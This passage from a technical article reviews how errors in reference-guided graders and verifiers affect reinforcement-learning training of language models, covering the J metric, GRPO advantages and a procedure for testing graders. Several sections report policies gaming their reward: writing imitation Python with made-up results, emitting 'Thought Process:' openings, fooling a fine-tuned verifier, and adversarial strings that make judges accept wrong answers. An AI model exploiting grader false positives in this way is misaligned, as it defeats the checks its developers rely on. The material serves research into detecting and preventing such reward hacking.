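*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2026), which Gupta and Joshi also describe, tested adversarial training during reinforcement learning. The researchers searched for short strings that made a judge accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned the judge on them. The average number of false positives per training run fell from 655 to 42, and the fine-tuning prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused across two datasets. The strings were unrelated to the reference, so the result doesn't show that the same training would work against wording an answer shares with the reference. An evaluator who tries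 it should pair each wrong answer with a correct one, as in the test.

### Turning recurring errors into checked rules

Zhao and colleagues' AutoVerifier repairs the code and the prompt around a language model without changing the model itself. It runs the current verifier on 5,000 labelled examples and groups the errors. For each recurring error, a language model drafts a *rule card*, which states when the new rule applies, how it compares the answers and when it should give no verdict. The card becomes a code module if fixed code can do the comparison, and otherwise becomes guidance in the prompt of the model that handles the remaining cases.

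One card covers a question that asks for a torque in newton metres. The reference is "6.79Nm" and the response is "6.79". The module accepts the bare number only if the question fixes the unit and the response has a single final number. A module has to pass four checks before it enters the verifier:

1. It gives the right verdict on the examples that motivated it.
2. It rejects or leaves undecided the counterexamples, the near misses that share a right answer's surface form.
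3. It covers cases that existing modules don't.
4. It causes no new errors by its own verdicts on the full set of 5,000 examples.

The counterexamples are high-overlap wrong answers, so each attempt to fix a false negative with this procedure also tests for false positives. Zhao and colleagues also tried a few generic shortcut rules, which decided 502 benchmark cases but introduced 15 new errors.

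With GPT-5.4-Mini as the model, the new prompt raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 91.03% with the official prompts to 91.29%. Adding the code modules raised it to 93.05%. The modules decided 2,665 cases (32% of the total), all in agreement with the benchmark labels, and corrected 149 of the model's errors. Zhao and colleagues don't give separate false-negative and false-positive rates for the whole system.

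Only 11 of the 149 corrections came from modules that compare strings and sequences, while 38 came from modules that detect invalid or conflicting outputs. Zhao and colleagues' rule for short answers does not grade aliases and synonyms that require outside knowledge, so "lunar gravity" would still go to the language model. This repair therefore suits notation, units and contradictory final answers better than free rewording.

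### Testing the repair on unseen cases

A repaired grader may pass the old test only because the repair contains the test's answers. If "lunar gravity" has been added to the references, accepting that phrase doesn't show whether the grader would accept "the Moon's gravitational attraction". The retest needs new questions, not just new rewrites of the old ones, and should include some kinds of rewrite and wrong answer that the repair didn't use. Zhao and colleagues removed construction examples that matched benchmark questions, and froze the code, prompt and order of modules before scoring.

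*AdvJudge-Zero* trained judges on one set of harmful strings, then ran a new search and found other strings that still produced false-positive rates of 8.75% to 31%. A test that reused the first set would have missed the new ones.

### What J measures

Even a repaired grader makes mistakes, and their effect on training depends partly on how well it separates correct from wrong responses. The usual measure of this is

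J = 1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate.

The grader rewards a correct response with probability 1 − FNR and a wrong one with probability FPR, so J is the first probability minus the second. J is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that decides by coin toss, and negative for one that rewards wrong responses more often than correct ones.

In GRPO, the *advantage* of a response is its reward minus the average reward for the group of responses to the same question, divided by the group's standard deviation σ. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If a grader's errors depend only on whether a response is correct, the expected gap between correct and wrong responses after subtracting the average is J. The learning signal is therefore exactly proportional to J in methods that only subtract the average. GRPO also divides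 by σ, which changes the gap to J/σ.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived what this means for GRPO. In the simplest version of their model, with no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the share p of wrong responses to a question changes at a rate proportional to

−(J/σ) × p²(1 − p)².

Accuracy rises if J is positive, stays the same if J is zero and falls if J is negative. Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors slow learning without changing where it ends, and that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. The doubling holds when half the responses are wrong. If the grader makes each type of error 25% of the time and only 1% of responses are wrong, then by the same equation learning is about one-ninth as fast as with a perfect grader.

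The theory was tested by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python code while randomly flipping the unit tests' verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of validation problems.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
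| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction of learning followed the sign of J. The runs lasted only 1,410 steps, so they don't show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up.

In the two runs with a J of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues say this supports their formula for late training, but that formula predicts the opposite, with faster learning when there are no false negatives. Their basic equation explains the result better. With 12.8% of responses correct, σ is about 0.44 in the run with false positives and 0.19 in the run with false negatives, so the second should learn more than twice as fast at first.

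### How training can reward wording

J averages over all correct responses and all wrong ones, so we can't tell from J whether the grader also rewards wording. Suppose a policy writes four responses to one question, and the grader accepts the two that overlap heavily with the reference. The mean and standard deviation of the reward are both 0.5.

| Response | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with a perfect grader |
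|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, high overlap | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Wrong, high overlap | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Correct, low overlap | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Wrong, low overlap | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Both error rates are 50%, so J is 0 and the theory predicts no learning. But training still makes both high-overlap responses more likely and both low-overlap ones less likely, whether or not they are correct.

A grader with a high J can have a weaker form of the same problem. Graders A and B from the measurement example both have a J of 0.77. If the four kinds of response are equally common, B gives the same average reward at high and low overlap, while A rewards 57% of high-overlap responses and 40% of low-overlap ones. This 17-point difference is the average of A's two overlap gaps.

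The problem is worse on questions that the policy can't yet answer. If all four responses are wrong and the grader accepts one because its wording overlaps with the reference, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The accepted response then has an advantage of +1.73, the same as a lone correct response would get under a perfect grader. The policy can learn nothing from that group except to overlap with the reference.

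The policy never sees the reference, but it could still learn to overlap with it in at least three ways:

- Stock phrasing. If the same people wrote all the references, the policy can pick up their usual sentence patterns and technical terms.
- Words from the question. References often repeat the question's entities, as in "A stopped clock shows the correct time more often", so restating the question raises overlap.
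- Several answers at once. A response that lists the Moon, the Sun and the wind is more likely to contain the reference's key word than a response that names only one.

These are inferences from how the reward works, and no study seems to have tested them with an otherwise accurate reference-guided grader. Two results make them plausible. Su and colleagues trained a policy with word overlap as its only reward, and it was less accurate than the untrained model. Gupta and Joshi describe an inductive-logic study in which policies learned to list the labels of individual cases instead of finding the general rule, because the checker tested only the labels.

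### Evidence from training runs

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random errors with *systematic* ones, which depend on some property of the response. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program could check every answer, and added errors to the checker. The table gives accuracy on new problems after training.

| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
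|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers containing a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. But some losses remained when training ended. OLMo finished at about 80% when the checker rejected half of the correct answers at random.

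Wrong answers within 10% of the right one are the closest equivalent here to wrong answers with high overlap. By about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly all wrong answers, and progress stalled because almost every response earned the same reward. When Egashira and colleagues halved the accepted range so that it lay only above or only below the right answer, the checker made fewer errors at the start, but the policy ended up worse.

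The "python" run also contradicts the prediction from J. The checker never rejected a correct answer, so J could not fall below zero, yet accuracy fell almost to zero. The theory assumes that the checker's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, but here the policy learned to write imitation Python code with made-up results. "Certainly" did less harm because the policy could add that word to correct reasoning.

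Egashira and colleagues explain such differences by how often the trigger appears at the start and by its *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that responses containing it would get from a perfect grader. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and those with a positive one usually led to a plateau. An evaluator could calculate the conditional advantage of high overlap in the same way. In the group of four above, it is zero because one of the two high-overlap responses is correct and the other is wrong. If the policy's high-overlap responses were mostly wrong, it would be negative, and rewarding overlap would be more dangerous.

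The results were similar across three random seeds and on a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But every test used the same arithmetic task with errors the researchers had designed, and none varied the wording of a prose answer.

Graders with natural errors have caused similar failures. Gupta and Joshi report that in Huang and colleagues' runs, a policy learned to fool a fine-tuned verifier that writes out its judgement, and the training reward diverged from true accuracy near step 450. The policy did not fool a verifier that only classifies responses. The rule-based verifier avoided this failure, but its false negatives limited the policy's final accuracy. The fine-tuned verifier had been more accurate on fixed responses, so choosing by a static test would have favoured the grader that failed in training.

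Yan and colleagues' *VerifyBench* roughly links a judge's static accuracy to the results of training with it. Judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left a policy worse than it started, while those with 92% or more improved it. These figures can't serve as general thresholds because they come from particular judges and tasks.

Some systematic false positives don't spread through training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained policies on programming tasks with weak tests that passed some faulty code. Gupta and Joshi give its main result as 8.37 points of extra training reward, with a difference of only 0.20 on held-out problems. The accepted bugs were concentrated in certain tasks, and repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false positives. Someone repairing a reference-guided grader should similarly look for questions with unusually high error rates before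 rewriting the whole grader.

### Where the survey finds agreement and dispute

Gupta and Joshi conclude in their survey that the type of error matters more than the error rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, although they can lower final accuracy when training has a fixed length or penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point. False positives that the policy can learn to trigger may cause a plateau or collapse.

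Tolerance of random errors also depends on the model. In one cited study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, although J was still 0.4. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so the evidence may make training look more robust than it is.

Researchers disagree about whether to choose a grader for its J or its precision. According to the survey, *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) recommends precision, while Rad and colleagues recommend J. For the invented rule from the start of this section, adding the small model raises J from 0.80 to 0.91 but lowers precision from 100%, so the two recommendations favor different graders. The last column compares the speed of learning using Rad and colleagues' equation.

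| Correct responses | Precision with the small model | Speed compared with the rule alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 24% slower |
| 20% | 83% | 1% slower |
| 80% | 99% | 31% faster |

If errors are random, precision is therefore the better guide while most responses are wrong, and J becomes more useful as the policy improves. The equation probably overstates the early advantage of the rule alone, because it ignores small groups in which no response earns a reward, and the policy learns nothing from those groups. Early in Xu and colleagues' training runs, Prime Verifier marked every response wrong for 50% of questions, compared with only 35% for their language-model judges. Neither precision nor J is enough if the policy can learn to trigger the false positives.

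Some training methods try to correct for a grader's known error rates instead of repairing the grader. Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by sending about 10% of the answers that a rule rejects to a small verifier. According to the survey, this and a related correction have been tested only on errors that the policy does not exploit, so they are no substitute for removing false positives caused by wording.

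### A procedure for deciding

1. Before running the grader, set a limit for each combination of correctness and overlap. Compare it with the upper end of the error rate's 95% interval, not with the rate itself. No study has established suitable limits, so those below are only an example. They are strictest for wrong answers with high overlap, the errors a policy could learn to exploit.

| Responses | Example limit | Upper end for grader A, from 100 cases | Result |
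|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, high overlap | 10% rejected | 9.8% | pass |
| Correct, low overlap | 35% rejected | 31.1% | pass |
| Wrong, high overlap | 5% accepted | 26.7% | fail |
| Wrong, low overlap | 10% accepted | 7.0% | pass |

Grader A fails despite its J of 0.77. A grader must grade at least 73 cases without a mistake to meet a 5% limit, and 189 to meet a 2% limit.

2. If the grader fails, repair it and repeat the test on unseen questions. A grader that rejects too many correct answers may still be usable, but it will slow training and may teach the policy to imitate the reference's wording.

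3. Submit responses that a policy might discover: an empty answer, a single punctuation mark, an opening such as "Thought process:", the question restated, and a list of candidate answers. If the grader accepts any of these as a matter of routine, don't train on it.

4. Run a short trial with several random seeds and, if possible, two model families. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, 5 of 10 runs on a mathematics dataset collapsed, so a single successful run is weak evidence. Include a run with random rewards as well. Such rewards raised one Qwen model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, possibly because the model had already seen the questions, so a higher score doesn't prove that the grader works.

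5. During training, regularly draw a random sample of the policy's own responses and have people label them without seeing the verdicts. Recalculate the error rates, the share of responses with high overlap, and the conditional advantage of those responses. The first check should come well before step 50, when near misses had already taken over in Egashira and colleagues' runs. Later checks are still necessary, since Huang and colleagues' policy didn't begin to exploit its verifier until about step 450.

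Training should stop if any of these signs appears:

- The reward keeps rising while accuracy on the human-labelled samples stays level or falls.
- The grader exceeds its limit for accepting wrong answers with high overlap, or such answers make up a growing share of those it accepts.
- Nearly every response earns a reward although people mark many of them wrong.
- Responses become empty, begin in the same way, restate the question at length or list several answers. In one run that the survey describes, 94% of the policy's outputs had become "Thought Process:".

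After stopping training, the developer should return to a version of the policy from before the first warning sign, repair the grader and test it again. Occasionally using a perfect checker may not be enough. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using one every ten steps largely repaired the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using one every two steps. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger, so it could exploit the faulty grader again once the perfect checker was removed.
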